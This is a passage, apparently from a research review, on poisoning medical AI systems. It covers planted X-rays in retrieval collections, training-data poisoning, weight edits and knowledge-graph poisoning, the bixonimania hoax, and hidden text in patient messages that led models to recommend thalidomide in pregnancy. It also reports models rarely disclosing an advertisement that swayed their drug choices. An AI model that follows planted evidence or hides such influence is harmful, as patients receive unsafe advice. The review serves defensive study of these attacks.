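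Yang and colleagues used the clustering to avoid having to plant far more images. They sorted a sample of the collection into 40 groups of similar images and chose one image to plant for each group. They then altered each chosen image, too slightly for a person to notice, so that its vector moved towards the centre of its group. New X-rays tend to fall near one of these centres, so the attacker can prepare for them without having seen them. In one example, a planted item reached the top five results for 0.01% of test images without the alteration and about 5% with it.

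One such image has little effect, but the 40 together covered most of the collection. In a public set of chest X-rays where planted pairs made up less than 1% of the collection, at least one planted item ranked first for 33% of the test images, in the top three for 61% and in the top five for 76%. When Yang and colleagues raised the share to 8%, a planted item reached the top five for nearly every test image.

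This attacker needs a sample of the collection and a way to add to it, but does not need the clinicians' queries. Yang and colleagues say that an attacker could obtain the sample by repeatedly querying the system and saving what it returns, which could work if the service displays the retrieved cases. The attacker also needs either the retriever's parameters or many chances to test how an altered image scores. Retrievers that anyone can download, like those in the experiment, provide both. Adding to the collection is harder. Adding to a hospital archive would require an insider or a stolen account, while a shared teaching collection might accept contributions.

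Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, describe MedThreatRAG, an attack which assumes that an attacker can add false pairs of images and reports through a system's permitted updates. The attacker can't inspect the existing collection, although some versions of the attack use the retriever's internal workings. The planted material includes misleading reports, synthetic X-rays and pairs in which the image and the report contradict each other.

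The final answers were graded by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a model's positive findings that are correct with the share of real findings it detects. On the same public set of chest X-rays, a medical model scored 58.0 without retrieval and 79.0 with retrieval from a clean collection. Combined image and text attacks reduced the score to 59.3 at what the paper calls 15% density and to 51.4 at 35%. The lighter attack removed almost all the benefit of retrieval, and the heavier one pushed the score below what the model achieved without retrieval.

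These results are less informative about whether planted material reaches the model. Zuo and colleagues do not report how often the retriever fetched a planted pair, so a lower score could mean that it fetched many fakes with a mild effect or fewer with a severe one. They conclude that even a single planted item can steer an answer, but the results they report are for densities of 15% and 35%. If density means the share of the collection, the higher figure would require replacing about a third of a clinical archive, which few outsiders could do unnoticed. The attack by Yang and colleagues, which used under 1%, is the more realistic threat.

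Written evidence could be crowded in a similar way. Abstracts of trials of a popular drug use much the same vocabulary and structure, so an attacker might write one document that lies near many possible questions about the drug. But many genuine abstracts would lie near those questions for the same reason. No one has yet run the equivalent experiment on trial abstracts, and text is harder than an image to alter without a reader noticing.

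### Routes that bypass retrieval

An attacker can also avoid competing for rank by adding text to patients' messages, as Lee and colleagues did, or by changing what the model has learned. Alber and colleagues tested the second method in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), which reports the experiment with 0.001% of training tokens mentioned earlier. They inserted medical misinformation into The Pile, a public collection of text that developers have used for training, and compared models trained on the altered and original versions. The corrupted models did as well as the clean ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital that relied on those tests to choose a model would have had no warning.

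An outsider would have to publish the text and hope that developers collected it. The researchers put the text into the training data themselves, so they did not test whether an outsider's pages would pass a developer's selection and filtering.

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han and colleagues (2024) edited about 1.1% of a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The edited model repeated the false biomedical claims they had chosen but still performed well on other medical tasks. They tested the method on 1,025 false statements. An outsider can't do this to a model that runs only on its developer's servers, and would have to persuade a hospital or software company to install an altered copy of a downloadable model.

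Both attacks target the model's memory, so answering from retrieved documents offers some protection. That protection is weaker if the system searches with the model's draft answer, as in one pipeline that Kim and colleagues tested. If the model has learned a false claim about a drug, the draft could repeat it, and a planted paper making the same claim would then rank higher in the search. This risk follows from the design, but neither attack was tested in such a pipeline.

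A third route is through medical knowledge graphs, which are databases of links between drugs, diseases and genes that software extracts from large numbers of papers. Researchers use these graphs to look for new uses of existing drugs, and some AI systems retrieve from them instead of from ordinary text. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024) describes Scorpius, a program that writes a fake abstract linking a chosen drug to a chosen disease. In a graph built from 3.8 million papers, adding one fake abstract moved the drug from the top 1,000 candidates for the disease into the top ten for 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs tested.

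That attacker needs to get only one abstract into the papers used to build the graph. Posting a preprint might be enough if the builders include preprints; if they use only journal articles, a journal has to accept the paper. Once the software has extracted the link, the false claim no longer has to resemble anyone's question, because any search of the graph for that disease can return it. The experiment measured the drug's rank in the graph and did not test whether a language model would then recommend the drug.

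## Cases outside the laboratory

The experiments in the previous section ran on systems that researchers had built or copied. Outsiders know much less about public chatbots, because the makers rarely publish what these systems search or how they rank the results. The evidence about them comes mainly from one hoax and from audits of the websites they link to. As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of someone maliciously planting medical material and changing an AI system's answers.

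### The invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, the Swedish researcher mentioned earlier, and her team invented "bixonimania" for the hoax, a condition that supposedly discolours the eyelids of people exposed to blue light from screens. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she was teaching students how language models work and wanted an example they could trace from the first mention of a disease to a chatbot's answer. The name first appeared in a blog post in March 2024. Her team then posted one preprint on 26 April and another on 6 May, with a lead author from a nonexistent university.

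The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), is openly absurd. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", and the title describes a trial with "an r-BS design". The methods section calls the participants "made-up individuals", and the funders include the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. A dermatologist would notice that some patients have skin types Q and Z, on a scale that runs from I to VI. The supposed blue light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, mostly green to red.

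Someone who saw only the abstract would have had fewer warnings. Apart from the skin types and the wavelengths, it reads like an ordinary summary of a randomised trial, with a control group and a statistically significant result. A retriever may have given a model the abstract without the jokes later in the paper. The reference list also makes the disease look established. Three of the nine references have bixonimania in the title, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team invented it.

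Chatbots soon described the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine, summarising a report by Chris Stokel-Walker in *Nature*, gives examples from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini said too much blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. According to Straight Arrow News, one chatbot said the disease affected one in 90,000 people. That figure is not in the second preprint, so either it came from another part of the hoax or the chatbot made it up.

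Some of these answers were responses to questions that used the name bixonimania. Such questions are the easiest for an attacker to influence, because no genuine document contained the word to compete with the planted text. A chatbot may also accept a name that the user supplies, which could explain Copilot's remark, since it contains nothing specific. Gemini's answer is better evidence because it connected the name with blue light, and that connection almost certainly came from the planted text unless the user had mentioned both.

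Asking about symptoms was a harder test. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described pink eyelids, the first suggestions were conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen. This fits the earlier suggestion that planted text has less effect when it competes with genuine documents. She did not say how often she repeated the conversation, so her account doesn't show how likely a patient was to get the false diagnosis.

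### Training or live search

Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax mainly to reach models through their training data. She knew that developers train models on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and expected credible-looking text in it to reappear in answers, though she doubted that so few posts would be enough.

Any planted material in the earliest answers, from April 2024, almost certainly came from live search rather than training text. The first blog post was only about six weeks old at the end of that month, and developers usually need months to collect text, train a model and release it. The route for answers given in 2025 is unknown, because by then the posts were old enough to be in a model's training text as well. The route affects how easily a developer can correct the error, because taking down a page stops a live search from finding it but does not remove what a model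 has already learned.

### From a preprint to a medical journal

In November 2024 the claim appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in India. They described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light, and wrote that research on its mechanism was under way. This description came in a passage about screen time, which averaged 6.6 hours among their patients with severe dark circles and 3.1 hours among those with mild ones. The invented disease therefore seemed to support a real finding.

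Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made chatbots more confident that the disease was real. That is plausible, but she did not describe comparing their answers before and after the article came out.

The article shows a weakness in relying on vetted sources, because the hoaxers did not need a journal to accept a paper of their own. Real researchers with real patients cited the preprint, and their article then entered PubMed Central, the US government's archive of full-text papers. A tool that searched only journal articles could have retrieved the false sentence, although there is no evidence that any did.

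*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. The journal's notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), states that the editors lost confidence in the work's accuracy and provenance because of three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. It also states that the authors disagree with the decision. The notice for the second preprint, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), dates the withdrawal to 10 April 2026, three days after *Nature* published its report and almost two years after the preprint went online.

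Chatbots' answers were changing by then. Straight Arrow News, citing *Nature*, says that in March 2026 Perplexity still described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT said it was probably made up or a fringe idea. ChatGPT gave this answer before *Nature* publicised the hoax, which slightly supports OpenAI's claim that its newer models are more reliable. In April the news site ran its own test with Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. None mentioned the disease when asked about dark circles or sore, itchy eyes, and all three said it was not real when asked about it by name. By then, they could have found news stories about the hoax.

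### Private clinics as sources

Private stem cell clinics influence chatbots without a hoax, because chatbots cite the web pages that clinics publish to attract patients. In a study published in *Connections Digital Health & AI*, a BMJ journal, Jeremy Snyder and colleagues measured how often this happens. According to Simon Fraser University, where Snyder works, the researchers asked six chatbots about stem cells for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, including whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's.

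HeadTopics' *SFU Study Reveals AI Chatbots Promote For-Profit Stem Cell Clinics* gives more of the method. The researchers put 18 questions to each chatbot from each of five cities, which makes 540 queries, and told the chatbots to include sources with links. The answers contained 5,025 links, or about nine each. Businesses selling treatments accounted for 23.4% of the links, research institutions for 49.1%, and government and other public institutions for only 3.7%. The proportion of links to businesses varied enormously between chatbots:

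| Chatbot | Share of links leading to for-profit providers |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

The exact number of commercial links is uncertain. HeadTopics reports 1,101, but 23.4% of 5,025 is about 1,176. The figures would agree if the researchers calculated the percentage from roughly 4,700 links, perhaps after excluding some that did not work, but neither account mentions this. HeadTopics also describes the 23.4% as a share of answers, when it is a share of links. The share of answers with at least one commercial link is probably higher, since each answer had about nine links.

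All six chatbots received the same questions, so the supply of clinic pages on the web cannot explain why Llama linked to them so much more often than Grok. The systems must differ in how they find or choose sources. A low share of clinic links doesn't make a chatbot reliable, since Grok also fabricated references. The percentages classify pages by owner and don't measure how many were false, though Snyder says many of the stem cell businesses made unsupported claims about treating the three conditions.

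The study contains one hint of deliberate manipulation. About 17% of the commercial links, or roughly 200, led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, an autism therapy that the researchers had not asked about. They believe these clinics wrote about stem cells purely to appear in related searches, a form of search engine optimisation (designing pages to rank highly). But they inferred this motive from the mismatch between the pages and the clinics' business. Parents of autistic children ask about stem cells, so a clinic might have an ordinary reason to discuss them, and one that sells a different therapy might even advise against them. Even if the researchers are right, the clinics may have been targeting only search engines.

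The accounts do not establish how the clinics' pages reached each chatbot. Links to particular clinics and company news releases suggest live search, but a model can also reproduce a web address from its training. The route is clearer in an older example. The Niche's *Google AI overviews on stem cells are a bust so far* (2024), a post on a stem cell blog, says that Google's AI Overviews relied on the websites of unproven clinics more often than not. Google builds these summaries partly from live search results, so a clinic whose page already ranked well could influence them without doing anything more. The post discusses three examples but gives no count, so "more often than not" is the blogger's impression.

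### Promotion aimed at AI systems

The clinics' pages might have ranked just as well if chatbots did not exist. Generative engine optimisation, which Wen and colleagues warned about, is different because it is meant to influence AI answers. There appears to be no documented case of a health company paying for such work and measurably changing medical answers. The practice is legal in many forms, and companies have little reason to announce it.

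Models seem to favour products that are prominent online. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *KI bevorzugt oft teurere Medikamente* describes a study in *Nature Health* that asked five models which drugs to prescribe in various clinical situations. They tended to choose brand-name products or others that were easy to find online, such as those with a Wikipedia article. Their choices often differed from what US doctors commonly prescribe and were usually more expensive. Telling the models to consider newer or cheaper alternatives only partly solved the problem.

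This pattern could have arisen without any attempt to influence AI. A drug that has been on the market for decades has had more time to accumulate web pages, and some of the models' suggestions were outdated. It is also unknown whether the preference came from training or from live search. But if a drug's online visibility affects whether models suggest it, a company could benefit from publishing more about its product, even if every page were accurate.

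HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) reports on a controlled experiment that tested the effect of promotion more directly. In the study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran 258,559 queries on 12 models. In one test, the models chose among four named drugs for a described patient. They picked the advertised drug 35.0% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four combinations of model and scenario, the share rose from zero to 100%.

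Advertising produced no clear change when the promoted product was a supplement or a drug that suited the patient less well. Its influence was therefore strongest where several choices were medically reasonable, which is also where a doctor would be least likely to object. When models answered freely and chose the advertised drug, they disclosed the advertisement only 29.9% of the time. The researchers supplied the advertisements themselves, so the study doesn't show that any company has done this to a public chatbot or that a model would retrieve an advertisement from the web.

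### Why the lack of known attacks is weak evidence

To prove a malicious case, investigators would have to show that someone knowingly published false or misleading medical material to influence AI answers, and that the answers changed as a result. The clinics' pages don't meet this standard because nobody has shown that their owners meant to influence chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström did mean to, but as a test, and she consulted doctors and patients about how to limit the harm. She told Scientific American that others might be using the same method maliciously, but did not name a case.

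Lists of AI incidents can include tests, so counting every entry as an attack would give the wrong total. For example, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, covers the bixonimania hoax, which was an experiment.

The technique does not seem difficult. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the journalist Thomas Germain discusses a simple experiment in which he misled common AI tools about his talent for eating hot dogs. His demonstration did not involve medicine, but it makes it less likely that only specialists could mislead a public system.

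If someone has used the technique on medical answers, it may have left no trace. A chatbot usually answers one person in a private conversation, and the next person to ask may get a different answer. The attacker can edit or delete the planted page afterwards. The developer may have a log of what the system retrieved, but outsiders normally cannot inspect it.

A bad answer alone is also weak evidence of an attack, because chatbots often give bad answers without one. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes an audit of five popular chatbots in which half of the answers to clear medical questions were problematic to one of those degrees. A patient who received planted misinformation would have no particular reason to suspect more than an ordinary mistake.

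Bixonimania was unusually easy to trace because its name was new. Any chatbot that produced the name without being given it must have got it, directly or indirectly, from the hoax. A false claim that an existing drug prevents migraine would be harder to trace, because the drug and the disease would appear in thousands of genuine documents and investigators would have to work out which documents had affected the answer. One-sided promotion of the five favourable trials in the earlier example would be harder still to trace, since every document involved could be genuine.

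A rough calculation shows how little the absence of reports rules out. Suppose that *n* people have each run a successful campaign, and that each campaign independently has a probability *d* of public exposure. The probability that all of them remain secret is

(1 − *d*)^*n*.

If *d*, the probability that a campaign is exposed, were 5%, ten campaigns would all stay secret about 60% of the time, so hearing of none would be weak evidence that none existed. A hundred campaigns would all stay secret less than 1% of the time. But nobody knows the true value of *d*, and if it were 0.5%, even a hundred campaigns would all stay secret about 61% of the time.

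## Does a model follow bad evidence when good evidence is present?

A planted document that reaches the evidence pool usually appears alongside genuine ones, which some people expect to keep the model's answer correct. Amirshahi and colleagues tested this by controlling how much good and bad evidence each model received.

### The 49 questions and their documents

The 49 questions came from TREC, a series of search evaluations connected with NIST, the US standards agency. Twenty-two were about COVID-19 and came from the 2020 evaluation. The other 27 came from the 2021 evaluation and covered general health, including everyday remedies such as duct tape for warts. Each question had an accepted answer about whether the treatment works.

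Human assessors had already judged web pages on each question, rating a page helpful if it was credible and agreed with the medical consensus, and harmful if it contradicted the consensus. Amirshahi and colleagues used 422 helpful and 296 harmful pages. They added adversarial documents that other researchers had produced with language models, using six methods. The mildest method reworded an existing harmful page, another reversed the factual claims in a helpful one, and the most extreme invented a document from only the question and the wrong answer.

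They also worded each question in three ways. The neutral version asked whether, for example, the drug Dupixent can treat eczema. The second presupposed the correct answer, as when a user says that a doctor recommended Dupixent and asks how it works. The third presupposed the wrong answer, as when a user says they have heard that Dupixent can treat eczema but don't believe it.

The measure was the share of answers that agreed with the medical consensus, so an incomplete or badly explained answer could still count as correct. A separate language model classified the answers, and a second classifier agreed with it closely.

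### One document at a time

In the first experiment, each model received a single document or none. These are the percentages of correct answers to the 27 general health questions in their neutral wording:

| Document given to the model | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 81.6 | 70.4 |
| Helpful page | 98.2 | 98.7 | 97.4 |
| Harmful page | 37.7 | 43.4 | 36.0 |
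| Harmful page, paraphrased by a model | 62.9 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| Helpful page with its claims reversed | 34.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 |
| Invented document | 4.4 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

GPT-4.1 answered about 24 of these 27 questions correctly unaided, but it usually answered incorrectly after receiving one harmful page, and almost always did after receiving an invented document. Three open-weight models showed the same pattern. On these general questions, GPT-5 was slightly better than GPT-4.1 at resisting the harmful pages but no better at resisting the invented documents.

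The benefit of a helpful page is less certain than the damage from a harmful one. GPT-4.1's score with no document is based on only 27 answers, and its 95% confidence interval of 74% to 100% includes the 98.2% the model scored with a helpful page. The interval with a harmful page is 31% to 45%, entirely below the no-document range, so chance is very unlikely to explain that drop.

Paraphrased harmful pages did less damage than the originals. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest this is because documents reworked from existing material read less naturally than those written freely. If so, an attacker could do more damage with a newly written document than with a paraphrased one.

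On the COVID-19 questions, where the models were more resistant, GPT-4.1 was right 70.3% of the time with a harmful page and 19.2% with an invented document. Without any document, it answered 88.9% of the general questions correctly when the user's wording was neutral and 66.7% when the user presupposed the wrong answer. A helpful page raised that 66.7% to 93.0%, so good evidence can counter the effect of a user's mistaken belief.

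### One good document beside one bad one

In the second experiment, Amirshahi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two documents that disagreed, one helpful and one harmful or adversarial. They tried both orders, with up to ten pairs per question in each arrangement.

On the general questions, worded to presuppose the correct answer, GPT-4.1 answered correctly 1.7% of the time when given only an invented document. Adding a helpful page raised this to 39.1% when the helpful page came first and 45.0% when it came second. When the adversarial documents were modelled on real harmful pages about the same question, adding the helpful page raised the rate from 7.4% to 41.1% when it came first and 48.8% when it came second.

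GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of the same questions correctly with no documents. The invented document lowered its accuracy by about 91 percentage points, and adding the helpful page recovered only 37 to 43 of them. Amirshahi and colleagues correctly conclude that the helpful page limits the damage, but on these questions a system would have done much better retrieving nothing than retrieving one good document and one invented one.

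The COVID-19 results were better. With the documents modelled on harmful pages, the rate rose from 54.9% to 68.3% or 76.7%. The paper labels these figures as results for neutrally worded questions, but the starting rate matches its other results for questions that presupposed the correct answer.

A test with ordinary web pages gives a more reassuring result. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, assembled 920 pairs of real pages that gave opposite answers to the same health question. They used 81 questions from the same series of evaluations and asked models to answer only yes or no. Meditron3-8B in the table below is a version of Llama-3.1-8B with additional medical training. The figures are again percentages of correct answers:

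| Pages given to the model | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Meditron3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 80.2 | 77.9 | 82.4 |
| Correct page | 97.5 | 95.5 | 70.0 | 91.1 |
| Incorrect page | 64.5 | 42.3 | 37.8 | 60.8 |
| Both, correct page first | 94.5 | 83.3 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Both, incorrect page first | 81.1 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 79.8 |

GPT-4o did better with two contradictory pages than with none, so it must often have been able to tell which page was right. GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better or worse depending on the order of the pages, and both small models did worse with two pages than with none. These scores look higher than they should because the correct answer was "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 73.5%.

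GPT-4o did much better with mistaken web pages than GPT-4.1 did with invented documents, most likely because the invented documents were written only to argue for the wrong answer. Most people who publish a mistaken page about coffee and weight loss aren't trying to persuade a language model. But the two experiments also used different models and answer formats, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

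The order of the documents had no consistent effect. GPT-4o did 13 points better when the correct page came first, while GPT-4.1 did 6 to 8 points better when it came second. An attacker therefore could not rely on a particular position in the pool.

### Pools of ten passages

Real systems usually pass a model more than two documents, so Amirshahi and colleagues divided their documents into overlapping 512-word passages and gave GPT-4.1 ten at a time. In one test, a reranker chose the ten passages it scored as most relevant from all those available, and on average more than nine came from adversarial documents. GPT-4.1 then correctly answered 13.0% of the general questions and 24.9% of the COVID-19 questions when they were worded neutrally. When the user presupposed the wrong answer, the rate for general questions fell to 4.3%.

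The makeup of the collection explains much of this result. It held six adversarial documents for every helpful one, and adversarial documents made up over three quarters of the total before reranking. An attacker could not reach that proportion across PubMed, but might do so for a question with only two or three genuine papers.

In the other test, Amirshahi and colleagues built some pools with eight helpful passages and two false ones, and others with two helpful passages and eight false ones. This is the most direct test of skewed selection, because every pool contained good evidence and only the balance changed.

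GPT-4.1 was almost always right when eight of the ten passages were helpful and two were invented. On the general questions, it scored 100% against every kind of adversarial document when the user's wording was neutral or presupposed the correct answer. When the wording presupposed the wrong answer, the reported scores ranged from 95.6% to 100%. One invented document did far more harm when it was paired with a single good one.

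The results were very different when eight passages were false:

| Source of the eight false passages | Questions | The user presupposed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful pages, rewritten | COVID-19 | the correct answer | 94% |
| Harmful pages, paraphrased | COVID-19 | the correct answer | 88% |
| Documents modelled on harmful pages | COVID-19 | the correct answer | 37% |
| Invented documents | COVID-19 | the correct answer | 25% |
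| Helpful pages with claims reversed | General | the correct answer | 26% |
| Invented documents | General | the correct answer | 4% |
| Invented documents | General | the wrong answer | 0% |
| Documents modelled on harmful pages | General | the wrong answer | 0% |

The pool always contained two helpful passages, but they hardly improved the answers to the general questions. GPT-4.1 roughly followed the majority of the evidence, whether good or bad, and was right a little under half the time when given one helpful page and one invented document. Sun and Guo assumed the same majority rule when they calculated how publication bias misleads a search. The clear exception is the rewritten and paraphrased pages about COVID-19, where GPT-4.1 did not follow a false majority of eight to two. It had good knowledge of the subject, and the false passages were of the less persuasive kind.

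These percentages closely match fractions with denominators of 16 and 23, which suggests that each pool was tested on only about 16 COVID-19 questions and 23 general ones. If so, the 4% is a single correct answer. The difference between the two kinds of pool is much too large for the small samples to matter, but small differences between kinds of document are not reliable.

The majority passages also came first in every pool, and nobody ran the same pools with the passages shuffled, so the test does not separate the effect of the number of passages from the effect of their position. The number probably explains most of the result, because changing the order made little difference when GPT-4.1 saw only two documents.

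True passages could also mislead a model. In the earlier example of the ten trials, publicity about the five favourable trials could fill eight of the ten places in the pool, because several passages can describe the same trial. If a model counts passages, it will report that the drug works. Its medical knowledge would help less than it did on the COVID-19 questions, because it would not have learned a settled answer. This is an inference, since the eight passages in the experiment made false claims and every question had a known answer.

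### Conflicts among genuine papers

Medical evidence often conflicts even when no one has tampered with it. In *When Evidence Contradicts*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) studied this using consumer leaflets from the Australian medicines regulator. For each of 1,476 medicines, they asked six standard questions, such as what it is for and what its side effects are, and retrieved PubMed abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. Five open-weight models answered from five abstracts at a time, and the researchers compared the answers with the leaflets.

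The paper compares three sets of retrieved abstracts: those that ranked highest on a score based mostly on similarity to the question, those that contradicted the other retrieved abstracts the most, and those that contradicted them the least. It reports that the models' word overlap with the leaflets fell by an average of 18.2% when they received the most contradictory abstracts instead of the most similar ones, and warns that such conflicts are a critical weakness of retrieval in medicine.

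The paper's own results suggest a smaller effect. Averaged across the five models, scores were 12% to 13% lower with the most contradictory abstracts than with the most similar ones. Most of that gap has little to do with contradiction, because scores were also much lower with the least contradictory abstracts. The fairer comparison is between the most and least contradictory sets, which differed by only about 3.5%. Word overlap is also a poor measure of correctness, since a model can give sound advice without using a leaflet's wording.

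The study's more useful finding is that, among papers published since 2010, around half or more of the abstracts in each five-year period had high contradiction scores. The method may exaggerate this because it scores each pair of abstracts by their most contradictory pair of similar sentences, which gives long abstracts more chances to produce a high score. Even so, a model that answers medical questions will often receive genuine papers that conflict, so treating every conflict as a sign of attack would raise constant false alarms.

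### When every trial is false

For a new drug or a rare disease, the pool may contain no good evidence to counter the bad. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested how models behave in this situation. They started with 203 questions from Cochrane reviews and the reports of the relevant trials, an average of about two per question. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another.

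They then replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the trials, and left the rest unchanged. The replacement was a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illicit substance such as mustard gas. This produced a set of 809 altered questions called MedCounterFact. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered the questions, and all could answer "uncertain" if the evidence seemed doubtful.

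Without the trials, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments, such as a bowling ball, than for the real ones. With the trials, they answered much as they had for the real treatments. An instruction to be sceptical helped only a little. Even with it, every model's average rate of "uncertain" was less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones. Larger models and medically trained models were not noticeably more cautious.

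Mo and colleagues also examined the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. For toxic substances, up to 80% of the responses showed no sign that the model had noticed anything wrong. In one of the exceptions, a model objected that cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment and questioned the article. Another model noticed that a SIM card was odd but reasoned that it might be a flat, absorbable material.

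A further test tracked how one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, represented the word "toaster" internally as it processed trials in which a toaster was the treatment. After about six mentions, the model represented the word much as it would a real treatment. The same number of mentions scattered through unrelated trial text did not have this effect. The trial reports themselves, not just the repeated word or the medical setting, seem to have displaced the model's usual representation of the word.

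Some of this behaviour is reasonable. The questions were typically about what followed from "these studies", and a reader can correctly work out what absurd studies would imply. The made-up words are the clearest case, because the name of a drug approved last month is also unfamiliar to a model. A model that rejected trial reports containing unfamiliar names would be useless for new treatments. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear where faithfulness to the evidence should end. Their main complaint is that the models gave confident answers about poisons without a warning.

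Two remedies were tested on two small models. The first used another model to flag implausible evidence, and the second had the model answer from memory before it received the trials. Both made the models somewhat better at recognizing the problem, but they still tended to accept the implausible evidence.

### Clinical wording and fabricated studies

The form of a false claim may affect whether a model accepts it. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested this in a paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes the three kinds of material they used: real hospital discharge notes with one fabricated recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical cases written by physicians. One altered note told patients with bleeding from the oesophagus to drink cold milk.

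According to Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*, the models accepted false claims about 9% of the time when the claims were worded casually and 46% of the time when they were worded in formal clinical language. Overall, they accepted roughly one false claim in three. Omar's explanation is that models have learned to associate clinical language with authority but do not check whether a claim is true.

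The gap may overstate the effect of wording. Live Science describes the two versions as the same claim in different language, but Mount Sinai's account suggests that the notes and the Reddit posts contained different claims. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) likewise compares mistakes in discharge notes with mistakes in social media conversations. Models may recognise Reddit myths from training because these have often been publicly debunked, whereas a recommendation invented for the study would be unfamiliar however it was worded. Live Science and Reuters also report that 20 models were tested, while Mount Sinai reports nine.

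The study gave models a false claim, with no retrieved evidence to contradict it, and tested whether they would repeat it. It is relevant to planted documents because a fake trial report would use the clinical style that the models were most likely to accept.

Lee and colleagues went further and supplied fabricated studies, in the experiment with hidden text described earlier. They succeeded in 102 of 108 attempts on three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The first two gave the unsafe advice every time. Claude 3 Haiku did not give it in six of its 36 dialogues, including all three in which the hidden text promoted thalidomide, a drug known for causing birth defects, to a pregnant patient.

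They then tested the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models of 2025. With hidden text present, the models recommended the drug in 14 of 15 dialogues: GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five of theirs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five. Without hidden text, none of them recommended it in another 15 dialogues. The models' training certainly covered the danger of thalidomide in pregnancy, but this did not stop them from recommending it.

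Both experiments put the text in the user's own message instead of having the models retrieve it, and no genuine evidence about thalidomide accompanied it. The results therefore show that models can follow fabricated evidence that appears to come from the user, but not that they would follow the same text on a web page among other sources. The 102 successes are mixed evidence even for the first finding, because only five of the 12 scenarios used fabricated studies or guidelines. In the other seven, the hidden text tailored a plausible recommendation to the patient. The flagship test was also small, with one scenario and five dialogues per model.

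A follow-up question from the patient might make a model reconsider its advice, so Lee and colleagues had the patient ask about safety after the recommendation. The unsafe advice remained at the end of 75 of the 108 dialogues with the small models. For opioids, the attack did not cause all of this persistence, because ten of 36 untampered dialogues also ended with mildly inappropriate advice.

### Whether newer models resist better

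Most of these figures come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Larger models tended to be less susceptible in the *Lancet Digital Health* study, with some exceptions, according to the summary *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*. Results from the other experiments are mixed. When given invented documents, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 on the COVID-19 questions (31.1% correct against 19.2% with neutral wording) but no better on the general ones. The flagship models in Lee and colleagues' study accepted the claim about thalidomide that the much smaller Claude 3 Haiku had rejected, but this comparison is imperfect because the flagships faced a refined version of the attack.

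*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (March 2026) found that clinician input can push recent models toward either kind of recommendation. On their own, GPT-4o scored about 57 and Claude Opus 4.5 between 73 and 77. After an expert supplied context, they scored about 92 and 94.5. The newer model's lead shrank from at least 16 points to about three, so good input mattered more than the choice of model. A model that relies this heavily on good input may rely just as heavily on bad input unless it can distinguish between them.

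### Evidence that a model finds but does not read

All of these experiments gave the model the evidence directly. A system that searches the web must first choose which pages to open from a list of results, each with a title and a short extract (a snippet). The model may therefore never read good evidence that appears in the list.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, measured how often this happens with GPT-5.6 Luna, a light OpenAI model from 2026. They asked about 225 facts that had changed after the model's training, including 62 changes to US drug labels, so an outdated answer would show that it had not used current evidence. With its normal web search, Luna answered 53.6% of the time without opening a page. In one example, five months after a successor had taken over, it confirmed that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive and cited an old article on the company's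 website.

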